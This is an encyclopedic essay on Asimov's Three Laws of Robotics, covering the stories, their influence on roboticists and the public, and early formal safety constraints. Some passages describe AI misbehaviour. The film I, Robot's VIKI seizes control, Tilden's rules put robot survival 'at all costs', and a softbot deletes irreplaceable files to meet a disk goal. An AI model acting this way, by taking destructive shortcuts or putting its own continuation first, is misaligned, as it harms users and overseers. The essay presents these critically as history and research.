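# Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics: their influence on roboticists, roboethics and the laws of responsible robotics

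## The Three Laws in Asimov's stories

The Three Laws of Robotics are ranked rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised for the robots in his fiction. They put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Asimov based stories and novels on them for more than four decades. Engineers, journalists and legislators have since referred to them when discussing how real machines should behave.

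In the first story to contain all three, *Runaround* (1942), an engineer counts them off on his gloved fingers while he shelters from the sun on Mercury. Apart from a comma or two and a plural at the very end, the wording there is the one that readers know today:

1. The First Law begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and continues "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
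2. The Second Law begins "A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings" and adds an exception: "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. The Third Law begins "A robot must protect its own existence" and adds a condition: "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws create the ranking. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone but obey one that will wreck it, because obedience ranks above survival. Clarke (1993) worked out some of the consequences in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Computer*. A robot cannot help with murder or suicide. It apparently may not resist a human who orders its destruction, and it may defend itself against a person only if it can do so without injuring them.

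The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, gives a robot a duty to rescue humans and sets no limit on how far that duty goes. Without the clause, the law would only forbid injuring humans, and a robot could obey it by standing still. Asimov recalled in his autobiography that he added the clause because of Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem *The Latest Decalogue*, in which a mock commandment forbids killing but excuses the reader from trying to keep anyone alive.

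The clause also forces the robot to compare harms. Clarke cites *Robbie*, Asimov's first robot story, in which a robot nursemaid snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that she is winded. Read strictly, the law forbids this rescue in its first half and requires it in its second. The robot has to judge that being winded is less harmful than being hit by a tractor, but the law doesn't specify how to make that judgement.

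### Where the laws came from

Asimov began writing about robots because he was bored with the existing stories. The best-known models for these were Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that made the word "robot" famous. In *R.U.R.*, artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. In a passage that Clarke quotes, Asimov complained that the genre had one plot, in which robots destroyed their makers. He wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear behind the old plot, that artificial beings will turn on the people who make them.

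Asimov answered that fear as an engineer would: a dangerous machine needs a safeguard, and a competent manufacturer fits one. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should be "engineered to meet certain safety standards as any other machine should". A couple argue about this kind of safety in *Robbie*, one of the early stories collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The mother fears that some small part will come loose and the robot nursemaid will go berserk. Her husband replies that harm to a human is "a mathematical impossibility", because the robot would stop working long before a fault could alter the First Law.

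It is a little unclear who wrote the laws. Asimov credited John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and traced their formulation to a conversation the two had on 23 December 1940. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in the stories Asimov had brought him. The two accounts are compatible, and Asimov happily agreed when their friend, the writer Randall Garrett, later described the laws as the product of a partnership.

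The First Law appeared in print before the other two, in *Liar!* (May 1941). The robot in that story can read minds, and because it counts hurt feelings as harm, it tells people whatever they want to hear. All three laws first appeared together in *Runaround*, in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*.

### *Runaround*, step by step

Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have been on Mercury for twelve hours. They are there to report on reopening an abandoned mining station. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and only selenium will repair the banks. Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's radio fixes show him running in a rough circle around the pool. When the men get near him, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan, suggests a game of catch and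 runs off.

Powell works out the cause. In a robot's brain, each law sets up a "potential", a push of a certain strength, and the strongest push decides what the robot does. An order normally produces a stronger push than danger does, so a robot will walk into danger if told to. But Speedy cost as much as a battleship, and his manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in his model to protect the investment. Donovan had also treated the errand as routine and given the order casually, so the Second Law push was weak.

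Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, so the danger to Speedy grows as he gets closer. At some distance, the Third Law and the order balance. The Third Law drives him back if he goes closer, and the order draws him in if he moves farther away, so he ends up circling the pool where the two are equal.

Asimov gives no figures for any of this, so the numbers in the following model are inventions for the sake of illustration. Let the danger be 10 at the pool and fall by 2 with every mile, so that at a distance of *r* miles (up to five) it is 10 − 2*r*. The push back is this danger multiplied by the weight *w* of the robot's Third Law, and the order supplies a constant pull *P*. The robot stops where the two are equal:

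*w*(10 − 2*r*) = *P*, which gives *r* = 5 − *P*/(2*w*)

If *r* comes out negative, no balance point exists and the robot reaches the pool.

| Robot | Order | Pull forward (*P*) | Push back at the pool (10*w*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, *w* = 1 | Casual | 12 | 10 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy, *w* = 1.5 | Urgent | 16 | 15 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy, *w* = 1.5 | Casual | 12 | 15 | Stops one mile out |

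With these numbers, the robot stalls only when a casual order is combined with Speedy's strengthened Third Law. An ordinary robot would reach the selenium on a casual order, and Speedy would reach it on an urgent one. The balance is also stable. The pull toward the pool is 12, while the push back is 13.5 at half a mile and 9 at two miles, so the robot returns to the one-mile ring from either side.

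Speedy is in no state to take a new order, so the engineers first try Donovan's suggestion of driving him out of his circle by increasing the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, and the station has a supply. Two antique robots hurl jars of it on to the hot ground behind Speedy. He backs away and runs towards the men, then slows and drifts back to his circle as the gas disperses. In the model, if the acid adds 2 to the danger everywhere, the balance point moves from one mile to two, and it moves back when the gas clears. Powell concludes that they can only shift the position of the ring by working on the Second and Third Laws, so they need something outside both.

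Powell's remaining option is the First Law. He walks out into the sunlight, past the point from which he could return by himself, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The antique robot he rode out on reacts first. Its makers built it never to move without a human rider, but it comes after him and ignores his order to stay away. Then Speedy breaks out of his loop and carries Powell into the shade. In the model, a human life in danger adds a pull of perhaps 100, so quantities of 12 and 15 no longer matter. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in just over forty-two minutes.

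The problem in *Runaround* comes from how Speedy's brain applies the laws, not from their wording. As written, the laws are a strict ranking in which any order, however casual, outweighs any amount of danger to the robot. A robot that followed the text would have gone straight into the gas. Speedy's brain instead adds up weights, which reproduce the ranking only while each stays within its proper range. The manufacturer moved one weight out of range for commercial reasons, and nobody told the user what that meant for the way he gave orders.

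Speedy also did not know that two men would die without the selenium, because Donovan said only that they needed some. If Donovan had told him, the inaction clause would presumably have sent Speedy to the pool at once. A robot can apply a rule about harm only to harm it knows about, and Asimov later built a murder plot around that limitation.

### Changing the rules

In *Little Lost Robot* (March 1947), Asimov weakens the First Law. People in the story work near low doses of gamma radiation, which are reasonably safe for them for a limited time but ruin a robot's brain. Robots keep rushing in to rescue people who are in no real danger, because those people might forget to leave in time, and the radiation destroys the robots. The makers therefore produce a few robots without the inaction clause, so that their First Law only forbids them to harm human beings.

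Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of the series, considers this a terrible idea. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing that it is quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to. It would kill the person without either step breaking its modified First Law. The inaction clause closes this loophole but also makes the robots a nuisance, and the story offers no wording that would avoid both problems.

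In the novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley argues that people have been misquoting the First Law, and that an accurate version would forbid a robot to do anything that *to its knowledge* will harm a human being. A murderer can therefore use robots to kill without any of them breaking the law. One robot might be told to add a substance to some food without knowing that it is poison. A careful criminal can divide the task further, giving each of several robots a step that looks harmless so that none can recognise the crime. Baley applies the same reasoning to warfare, where an armed spacecraft with a robot brain and no crew might assume that all other ships are also uncrewed and fire on them without breaking the law.

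The last revision instead broadens the law. The Zeroth Law, so called because it ranks above the First, states that a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. SF Encyclopedia dates its explicit statement to the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) but finds the idea already in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), where vast immobile machines do very small harms to individuals for the greater good of mankind.

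The Zeroth Law permits a robot to injure a person if doing so benefits humanity, which the original First Law ruled out. Applying it also requires a calculation that nobody knows how to do. The first robot to act on it, Giskard, cannot be certain that his choice will benefit humanity in the end, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), another robot, Daneel, admits that the robots could never decide such cases in practice, because an injury to a person can be judged but humanity is an abstraction.

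Critics have read Asimov's robot stories as a whole as a demonstration that the laws fail. That reading calls for some caution, because a writer of puzzle stories needs his rules to go wrong. Asimov acknowledged this in a remark that Clarke reproduces, expressing relief that he could always find a new angle in "the 61 words of the Three Laws". The stories show ways in which such rules could fail, but not how often a real machine would fail in those ways, since Asimov chose both the rules and the emergencies.

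### Asimov's defence

Asimov argued that the laws apply to every tool, and he did not think he had written a catalogue of failures. In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a guest commentary for the home-computing magazine COMPUTE!, he claimed that the laws were obvious from the start and that he had merely been the first to put them into brief sentences. A knife must first be safe to use, so it has a handle. It must also do its job, so it has a sharp edge, as long as the edge is safe. Finally, it must survive the cutting, so the cutler makes it from tough material, as long as the toughness reduces neither safety nor effectiveness. Asimov found the same order of priorities in a sensible attitude to diet and exercise, and in the United States Constitution, which had to be safe from tyranny, then responsive to people's needs, then durable.

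People often asked Asimov whether anyone would use the laws to govern robots once robots could choose among courses of action. His stock answer was yes, because rational human beings have no other way of dealing with robots or anything else. He added that he always remembered, sadly, that human beings are not always rational.

Asimov's comparison between the Laws and the design of a knife is appealing, but it proves less than he wanted. A knife's handle protects only the person holding it, whereas the First Law covers every human being and requires a robot to refuse an order to stab someone. The First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, and nobody expects a knife to prevent accidents. The knife makes no decisions, so the comparison does support making demands of its maker, who chose the handle, the edge and the steel.

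Asimov's defence therefore conflates two questions that later writers on robots have had to separate. The first is how a robot should decide what to do. This is the question of machine ethics, the attempt to make machines themselves choose ethically acceptable actions. The Three Laws are formally an answer to it, since "a robot" is the subject of every sentence. The second question is how the people who design, make, sell and use robots should act, and the applied ethics that addresses it is called roboethics.

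*Runaround* raises the machine ethics question of how Speedy should weigh a casual order against the danger of corrosive gas. It also raises the roboethics question of whether a manufacturer may strengthen a robot's instinct for self-preservation because the robot is expensive, and then send it to Mercury with two men whose lives depend on its obedience. Rewording the laws in Speedy's brain would not settle that second question.

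## How the laws shaped roboticists and public expectations

People who credit Asimov with influencing robotics may mean that his stories drew people into the field, that his laws changed what those people built, or that the laws shaped what the public expects of robots. Several prominent roboticists have supported the first claim in their own words. Little evidence supports the second, and its clearest example is an engineer who rejected the laws. The evidence for the third is almost entirely anecdotal.

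Jordan (2018), who was planning a doctoral project on the subject, wrote in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* that news sites and technology magazines often credit science fiction with inspiring technology, but typically offer anecdotes without clear evidence of how a story contributed to a specific project, product or process. Most of the testimony about Asimov has the same weakness, because it explains why somebody became interested in robots but not how his stories contributed to their work.

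### Engineers who read Asimov

The best-known witness to the laws' influence is Joseph Engelberger, the American engineer and businessman who brought the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to market. George Devol invented the machine. Engelberger ran a company that made controls for heavy machinery and knew how to sell, so he was well placed to find money and customers. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Joseph F. Engelberger, a Leader of the Robot Revolution, Dies at 90*, William Whittaker, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described Engelberger's strengths as sales, marketing and finding uses for an emerging technology.

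Clarke repeats a claim that Engelberger's fascination with robots came from reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. This cannot be quite right, because Engelberger was born in 1925 and the book came out in 1950. But he was sixteen when *Runaround* appeared in a magazine, so he may well have read the stories individually and later remembered them as the book. The error doesn't discredit his account, but it suggests that the story became neater with retelling.

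Other accounts also credit Asimov with inspiring Engelberger. *Joseph F. Engelberger*, a blog post by the robotics company Robotiq, quotes his daughter Gay as saying the idea for the Unimate came from "some of his dreams and aspirations from the writing of Asimov". In *A Tribute to Joseph Engelberger The Father of Robotics*, the Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's trade body, describes him as inspired by Asimov and other science-fiction writers to imagine robots assisting people in all aspects of life. The daughter, the company and the association are all sympathetic to him, and they were looking back over half a century.

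Engelberger also had a commercial reason to tell the story, since an association with a famous author could help sales. He was a showman who took a Unimate on to *The Tonight Show* in 1966, where it sank a golf putt, poured a beer and directed the band. Still, he seems to have been sincere, since he asked Asimov to write the foreword to his textbook, *Robotics in Practice* (1980).

In the foreword, which he called "The Real Thing", Asimov recalled that he had begun writing about robots as a teenager in 1939 and had presented them as "simply well-designed machines", with no menace and no sentimentality. He had not seriously believed then that he would live to see robots at work, and he was delighted to be wrong. He conceded that industrial robots took people's jobs, but argued that any job a robot could do was mindless drudgery beneath human dignity, and that society could and should find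 better work for the people displaced.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that after Asimov's *Runaround* appeared in 1942, when he was fourteen, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. The story could plausibly have had this effect, because its plot depends on what is going on inside the brain of the robot Speedy. Minsky later contributed to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) cites his contribution as a sign that researchers also influence fiction.

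A generation later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), an essay on what he had learned in almost five decades of building robots very unlike Asimov's. He named Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke as his two favourite science-fiction writers in boyhood and offered his own three laws as a tribute to them.

These recollections seem sincere, and together they are strong evidence that Asimov's stories encouraged some people to work on robots, but they do not show how many. Interviewers ask successful roboticists about Asimov, but nobody asks the readers who loved the same stories and went into other fields. Teenagers who already liked machines were also more likely to buy *Astounding*, so their interest may have come before the reading. Robot designers also name *Star Wars* and Pixar's films as inspirations, which suggests that young enthusiasts would have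 found another inspiration without Asimov.

Asimov's contribution to the vocabulary is easier to establish. The word "robotics" first appeared in print in his 1941 story *Liar!*. He believed it was an existing word, formed like "physics" and "mechanics". By 1980 it was in the title of Engelberger's textbook, and it is now the ordinary name of the field. But people can adopt a word without adopting its inventor's ideas. The word "robot" comes from Čapek's play, and very few people who use it expect robots to revolt as they do in the play.

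### Did the laws change the machines?

The strongest claim that the Three Laws had a practical effect concerns Engelberger's choice of market. The Robotic Industries Association, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, wrote that the laws motivated him to put robots to work on tasks that were harmful to humans. The association compares the laws to the medical principle of first doing no harm.

If this is right, Asimov's laws affected factories by influencing a decision about where robots should work. But the same sentence in the association's account says that Engelberger expected manufacturers to be hard to persuade. A salesman who expected that would look for dangerous or unpleasant jobs anyway, because employers have the most trouble filling them. Both motives led to the same customers, and the association's account gives no way to tell them apart.

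The decision was also Engelberger's, not the robot's, so he was practising roboethics in the sense introduced earlier. He took a rule that Asimov had written for machines and applied something like it to his own business, which did not require a Unimate to have any awareness of humans.

The Unimate was a mechanical arm that stored a series of movements and repeated them. It could not apply either half of the First Law because it had no means of detecting a person in its path. Factories protected workers from such robots as they did from other powerful machinery, with fences around the working area and switches that stopped the machine.

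These precautions achieve part of what Asimov wanted by different means. If a fence keeps everybody out of reach, the arm cannot hit anyone, and the robot needs no concept of injury. But none of the precautions corresponds to the inaction clause. If a worker collapsed just outside the fence, the robot would go on welding. The stop switch looks like a crude version of the Second Law, but it cuts the power whatever the consequences, while one of Asimov's robots would refuse an order to stop if stopping allowed someone to come to harm.

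Asimov thought his laws described every well-made tool, so he might have cited the fence and the switch as evidence that he was right. But if a guard on a machine counts as an application of the First Law, manufacturers were applying the law long before Asimov published it in 1942, which makes it harder to credit him with any influence.

The Canadian robot builder Mark Tilden is a clearer example of someone who changed his machines because of the laws, in his case by abandoning them. He came to dismiss his early robots as wimpy because he had based them on Asimov's human-centred rules. In *The Evolution of Functional Robo-Ecologies* (Tilden, 1993), a text for the Ars Electronica festival, he set out three replacements for the robots he later called "wild". A robot must protect its existence "at all costs", obtain and maintain access to a source of power, and keep searching for better sources.

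Tilden wrote that Asimov's laws "make for good fiction, but alas, lousy robots". His own first rule is Asimov's Third Law without its conditions, and none of his rules mention obedience or human beings.

Tilden's reason was practical. He argued that almost every attempt to build a truly autonomous robot had failed, and that the exceptions had usually required enormous budgets, thousands of hours of work or both. Researchers had made progress on artificial reasoning but could not reliably connect it to a body that could survive in the real world. Tilden therefore started with survival. Working part-time at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, he had built nearly forty robots. Most ran on solar power, were smaller than a telephone and had so far needed no processor. He reported that some had been running for over three years.

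A robot without a processor cannot store a definition of a human being or a ranking of duties towards one, so Tilden's rules are better understood as instructions to the builder, who arranges the circuits so that the machine seeks light and keeps moving. He placed these machines together in what he called an ecology, where they had to cope with one another and their surroundings. Some had household jobs, such as cleaning windows or entertaining a cat. He found it surprisingly hard to build a robot with no purpose, because even the silliest self-contained mechanism would eventually fill some useful niche.

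Tilden could safely leave humans out because most of his robots were too small to do much damage. A solar-powered cat toy that puts its own survival first is harmless, but the same priority in a large industrial arm would be alarming. His experience therefore does not refute Asimov on safety, but it does support the narrower criticism that the Three Laws took for granted a robot that could already see, move and keep itself running, which were the problems roboticists were still struggling to solve.

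Brooks also borrowed Asimov's format but changed the contents. His first law holds that a robot's appearance leads people to expect certain abilities and a certain level of intelligence, and that they will not accept the robot unless it meets or slightly exceeds those expectations. Only the designer can follow this law, because the robot does not choose its own appearance, and following it means not making a robot look more intelligent than it is. Asimov's influence on both men is clear from their use of three "laws", but it is very hard to find in the machines.

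Science fiction may also influence machines through language models, which companies train on text that includes it. Nautilus, in *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), reports a theory that this is why chatbots so often act out apocalyptic scenarios. Daniel Wilson, a novelist and former roboticist, told the magazine that such systems have plenty of killer robots to imitate, and that this is partly why he has been writing hopeful futures. If the theory is correct, Asimov's well-behaved robots may influence chatbots too, but it would be extremely difficult to separate the effect of his stories from that of the other training text.

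### Counting the references

To replace anecdotes with counts, Jordan and several co-authors searched large collections of computing papers for references to science fiction, then read the papers to see what purpose the references served.

Jordan's first pilot study, published in 2017, looked only for references to *Star Trek*. For the second, Jordan and colleagues searched 5,812 papers in the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. The search, run in January 2018, found 83 papers that used at least one of six spellings of "science fiction". They set aside 31 that used the term trivially, such as papers on recommending films where science fiction was merely a genre. Of the remaining 52, only 21 named a particular work or author, and only 10, or about one in 580 of all the papers searched, were mainly about robots or artificial intelligence.

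One of the robot papers, a 2009 paper by Leila Takayama, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass on conflict between people and artificial agents, does cite a law. They observed that Asimov's Second Law ranks obedience above everything except avoiding harm to humans, and compared this with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose disobedience leads to the deaths of its crewmates. They used this comparison to introduce a research question about machines that refuse orders. Nothing in the passage suggests that they wanted to build the Second Law into anything.

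Jordan (2019) studied a larger collection in his dissertation, *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*. He found 1,647 papers containing the phrase "science fiction" in the digital library of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and drew a random sample of 500. The magazine *IEEE Computer*, which had published Clarke's analysis of the Three Laws, was the largest single source, with 133 of the 1,647 papers.

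Asimov ranked first among science-fiction authors in the sample by each of two counting methods. The table shows both counts for six of the authors.

| Author | Total mentions | Papers mentioning the author (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 111 | 28 |
| Norbert Wiener | 80 | 3 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 37 | 19 |
| William Gibson | 34 | 15 |
| Robert Heinlein | 27 | 9 |
| Karel Čapek | 14 | 7 |

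The number of papers is a better guide than total mentions, because a single enthusiast can inflate the total. All 80 mentions of Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, come from three papers. Asimov and *Star Trek* each appear in 28 papers, or 5.6 per cent of the sample. For Asimov, that suggests about 92 papers in the full collection, with a likely range of roughly 65 to 120 given ordinary sampling error. Seven papers in the sample mention *Runaround* and four mention *I, Robot* as a book.

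Asimov is the most familiar science fiction author in computing research, but Jordan concludes that science fiction is a niche topic in the field. Of the 500 papers, 380 use the phrase "science fiction" exactly once, and opinion pieces are the most common type, at 153. A passing mention of Asimov in an opinion piece is evidence that the writer has heard of him and expects readers to have heard of him too, but it is very weak evidence of how robots are designed.

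Jordan interprets his results more generously. He classifies 331 of the 500 papers (66 per cent) as drawing innovation or inspiration from science fiction, but 70 of these are in a category he labels "Unreal SF". Without them the share is 52 per cent. The classification also involves judgement, so he had a second reader check 125 papers. The two readers' agreement on how each paper used science fiction scored 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score is respectable, but the classification of individual papers is still open to dispute.

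A search for famous robots produced similarly modest numbers. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues, 2019) searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for 18 robots from Carnegie Mellon's Robot Hall of Fame and a list compiled by film fans. It found 121 relevant mentions, fewer than seven per robot, in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical or theoretical ones did, and most mentions were neutral or optimistic.

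These counts may understate science fiction's influence. The CHI and IEEE searches would both miss a paper that discussed the Three Laws without using the words "science fiction", and engineers may leave out a childhood inspiration because it looks unprofessional in a journal. Jordan and colleagues speculate that explicit references are only a fraction of the real influence, and they proposed interviewing researchers to find out. Their speculation is reasonable, but a small number of explicit references is not evidence of a larger hidden influence. In the published papers counted, researchers used science fiction for introductions, comparisons and the occasional idea.

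### What the public has learned about the laws

People who have never read Asimov can easily come across the First Law. In the film *Aliens* (1986), an android recites a close version of it. Two robots in the television series *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century* recite the laws after repairs, and the Firefox web browser has a hidden page about robots that includes the First Law. Writers and programmers evidently expect some of their audience to recognise the reference, but these examples don't show how many people do, or whether those people think the law applies to real machines.

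The Three Laws probably reached their widest audience through the film *I, Robot* (2004), which starred Will Smith and took its title from Asimov's book. In the film, an artificial intelligence called VIKI decides that humans cannot be trusted with their own future because they are destroying the planet. It sends an army of robots to take control, and they kill people who resist. VIKI's reasoning resembles the Zeroth Law, but the plot is the kind of robot uprising that Asimov had set out to avoid in his stories.

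Audiences therefore learned about the laws from a story in which the laws fail. A campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe" used the film's release to argue that real engineers should not rely on them. Any lesson viewers took from the film about robots was at least as likely to be a warning as a reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that frightening films shape public expectations more than the laws do. Jordan and colleagues describe a 2017 study of 22 people who had attended a match of the board game Go between a human and a machine. When asked what the term "AI" brought to mind, most participants described science-fiction films. Their examples included Skynet from *The Terminator*, HAL from *2001*, Ultron from the *Avengers* series and the machines in *The Matrix*, all of which turn on humans, as well as the sympathetic robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. None of the examples that Jordan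 and colleagues quote is an Asimov robot. However, 22 people who attended a Go match are not a representative sample of the public.

The roboticist Robin Murphy, who with David Woods has called on engineers to resist public pressure over the laws, also finds that robot fiction has stayed gloomy. *Science fiction to blame for robots' bad reputation*, in Cosmos, reports her comparison of how stories have explained robot vision. In a 1953 story by Fritz Leiber and in the film *Westworld* (1973), robots see only patches of heat and guess from the shape whether each is a man, a woman or a child. Later writers replaced this with neural networks and fast computers. The technical details improved, but writers still preferred dystopian settings. Researchers' references to fiction seem to favor less gloomy portrayals, judging by the papers counted by Mubin and colleagues.

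Journalists still use the laws to explain why AI is difficult to control. The *Nautilus* article, published on 24 September 2026, opens with Speedy circling the selenium pool, then moves on to chatbots, reports of psychosis and suicide among their users, and recent warnings from AI insiders about human extinction. It credits the laws with a major role in shaping real discussions of AI ethics. It also prints all three in full near the beginning, which suggests the editors did not expect readers to know them by heart.

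In a 1986 television interview described in *Nautilus*, Asimov said he was convinced that, of the millions of words of science fiction he had published, only the sixty or so in the Three Laws would survive a hundred years later. Writers were still trying to add to the laws almost forty years after the interview. In early 2025 the sociologist Dariusz Jemielniak proposed a fourth law in *IEEE Spectrum*, under which a robot or AI must not deceive a human being by impersonating one. He was responding to systems that produce fluent language and convincing images. The Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov had included a similar rule in a 1974 novel, requiring every robot to identify itself as a robot.

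Legislators have since imposed rules similar to Jemielniak's proposal. A European Union requirement to disclose that a bot is not human took effect in August 2026, and a Californian rule for companion chatbots took effect earlier that year. According to Nautilus, these rules bind the companies that make the systems and are not built into the machines. The similarity does not establish that either legislature got the idea from Jemielniak, Dilov or Asimov, since people who dislike being fooled by a machine could arrive at a disclosure rule independently.

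None of these examples measures what the public believes. A useful poll would ask whether robots on sale today have to obey a rule against harming humans, since people can recognise the First Law from a film and still know that a robot vacuum cleaner does not follow it. Nautilus cites no poll for its claim about the laws' influence. A survey of whether people fear robots would not show that influence either, because it could not separate the effect of the laws from that of *The Terminator*, news reports or an unpleasant experience at work.

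### Reassurance and false confidence

Asimov wanted his robots to be reassuring. In the 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that they were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it". People did not have to trust such a robot's character, so an engineer could, in principle, talk them out of the Frankenstein complex, Asimov's term for the fear that robots will turn on their creators.

In December 2003, a visitor to an American weblog sent a friend a link to a promotional website for the film *I, Robot*, and the friend responded with a lecture on artificial intelligence and the downfall of society. The visitor suggested that the site explain the Three Laws, apparently expecting them to ease such fears. Another visitor agreed, for the benefit of people who had not read Asimov in a while.

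Critics object that this comfort is undeserved. Someone who is afraid of a real robot and feels better after hearing about the First Law is relying on a belief that the machine has an unbreakable rule against harming people. No manufacturer can honestly promise that, so the belief that removes the fear also creates false confidence. Asimov's defenders and critics can therefore agree that the laws make some people less afraid, but disagree about whether this helps them.

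The harm done by expectations drawn from Asimov depends on how people act on them. Buying a robot vacuum cleaner because of a vague memory of his stories probably does no harm, but a factory worker who steps inside the fence because he assumes the robot arm will stop for him could be killed.

Asimov also taught readers to think of robots as manufactured products, with safeguards that engineers had considered in advance. This fairly describes a factory robot behind a fence, and it could reassure people without requiring the false belief that the robot understands anything. This more modest reassurance may be the more valuable part of his message, though it is less memorable than the laws.

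In fiction, the promise of safety often fails to persuade the characters or turns out to be false. The mother in *Robbie* gets rid of the robot despite her husband's assurances. In John Sladek's satirical novel *Tik-Tok* (1983), by contrast, society is convinced that "asimov circuits" restrain robots. The robot Tik-Tok discovers that his do not restrain him, becomes a murderer, and begins to suspect that the circuits are impossible and that robots merely believe in them as a sort of religion.

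Sladek's joke describes false confidence precisely, but it is not evidence that real people have it. The evidence that the laws reassure people is no better. Both sides rely on stories, passing remarks and guesses about what audiences absorb, and the interviews at the Go match suggest that the public thinks first of hostile machines. If false confidence is a problem, it may come from something other than the laws. Brooks worries about what a robot's appearance leads people to expect of it, and a robot with a friendly face could mislead someone who had never heard of Asimov.

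Researchers could test the laws' effect by giving one group of people the Three Laws to read and another group a page about fences and stop switches, then asking both how close they would be willing to stand to a moving robot arm. Comparing both with a third group that read nothing would show whether either text had made people bolder or more cautious.

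## The laws as an engineering goal

Fences and stop switches work well for a robot that stays in one place and repeats the same motions. They help less when a robot moves among people, and stopping can itself be dangerous. A robot steadying a patient on the stairs should not go limp because someone pressed a button. Engineers who treat the First Law as a specification have cases like this in mind. They accept that Asimov's wording is too vague to program, but they see it as their job to make it precise, much as a bridge designer turns "strong enough" into a load in tonnes.

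The case for the laws as an engineering goal is strongest for machines that choose their own methods. People who give orders usually specify the result and leave the method open, and nobody can list every harmful method in advance. A general rule against harm, ranked above the order, covers methods that the person giving the order never considered. Such a rule can be worth having even if it is incomplete, because without it the machine will carry out the order by any method that works.

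Between 1994 and 2017, four groups of researchers turned part of the First Law, or something close to it, into a quantity or condition they could check, and each had to decide what counted as harm.

### A program that must not lose files

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), subtitled "a call to arms", warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless their makers had some credible way to make them safe. Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, were thinking of software as well as robots. In one of their examples, a user tells a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks on a computer, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

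Weld and Etzioni settled for a program that accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking a list of constraints. They decided against giving the program a score for every possible state of the world and having it choose the plan with the best result, because it might have to examine every plan to find the best one. Making it prove in a general logic that each action was harmless would also take too long.

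Their main constraint is called *dont-disturb*. It takes a condition *C*, such as "this file exists", and forbids the program to make *C* false at any point. If *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start and *Wⱼ* is the state after the program's *j*th action, a plan obeys *dont-disturb(C)* when, for every *j*:

if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *Wⱼ*

The program does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. If a private file is readable by everyone when the program starts, the program may leave it that way. Constraints can therefore never contradict one another, since a program that does nothing obeys them all.

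In the disk example, the condition is that every file either exists on the disk or has a copy on tape. Suppose the program considers deleting the document *paper.tex*, which has no copy. The table shows how the condition applies to two possible plans.

| State of the world | On disk? | On tape? | On disk or on tape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Yes | No | True |
| Plan A: delete the file | No | No | False |
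| Plan B, step 1: copy the file to tape | Yes | Yes | True |
| Plan B, step 2: delete the file | No | Yes | True |

The program catches the problem while it is still planning. Before adding an action, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Here the answer is "if *paper.tex* is not on tape". The program then has four possible responses:

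- It can *disavow* the effect, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because *paper.tex* exists.
- It can *confront* the effect, if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, by making sure those circumstances do not arise. This fails because deleting a file always removes it.
- It can *evade* the effect by adding a step that keeps the constraint true, which in this case means copying the file to tape first.
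- It can *refuse* the action and look for another way to free space.

The softbot therefore either backs up the document before deleting it or leaves it alone. If it can't find a safe way to free enough space, it does not carry out the order, which is consistent with Asimov's ranking of the First Law above the Second.

A second constraint, *restore*, allows the program to make a condition false temporarily, provided that the condition is true again at the end. A program searching old mail may decompress the files as long as it compresses them afterwards. Direct orders override *restore*, so a user can ask for a result that leaves a file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni thus rank avoiding serious harm above obedience and avoiding minor harm below it, a distinction missing from the Three Laws.

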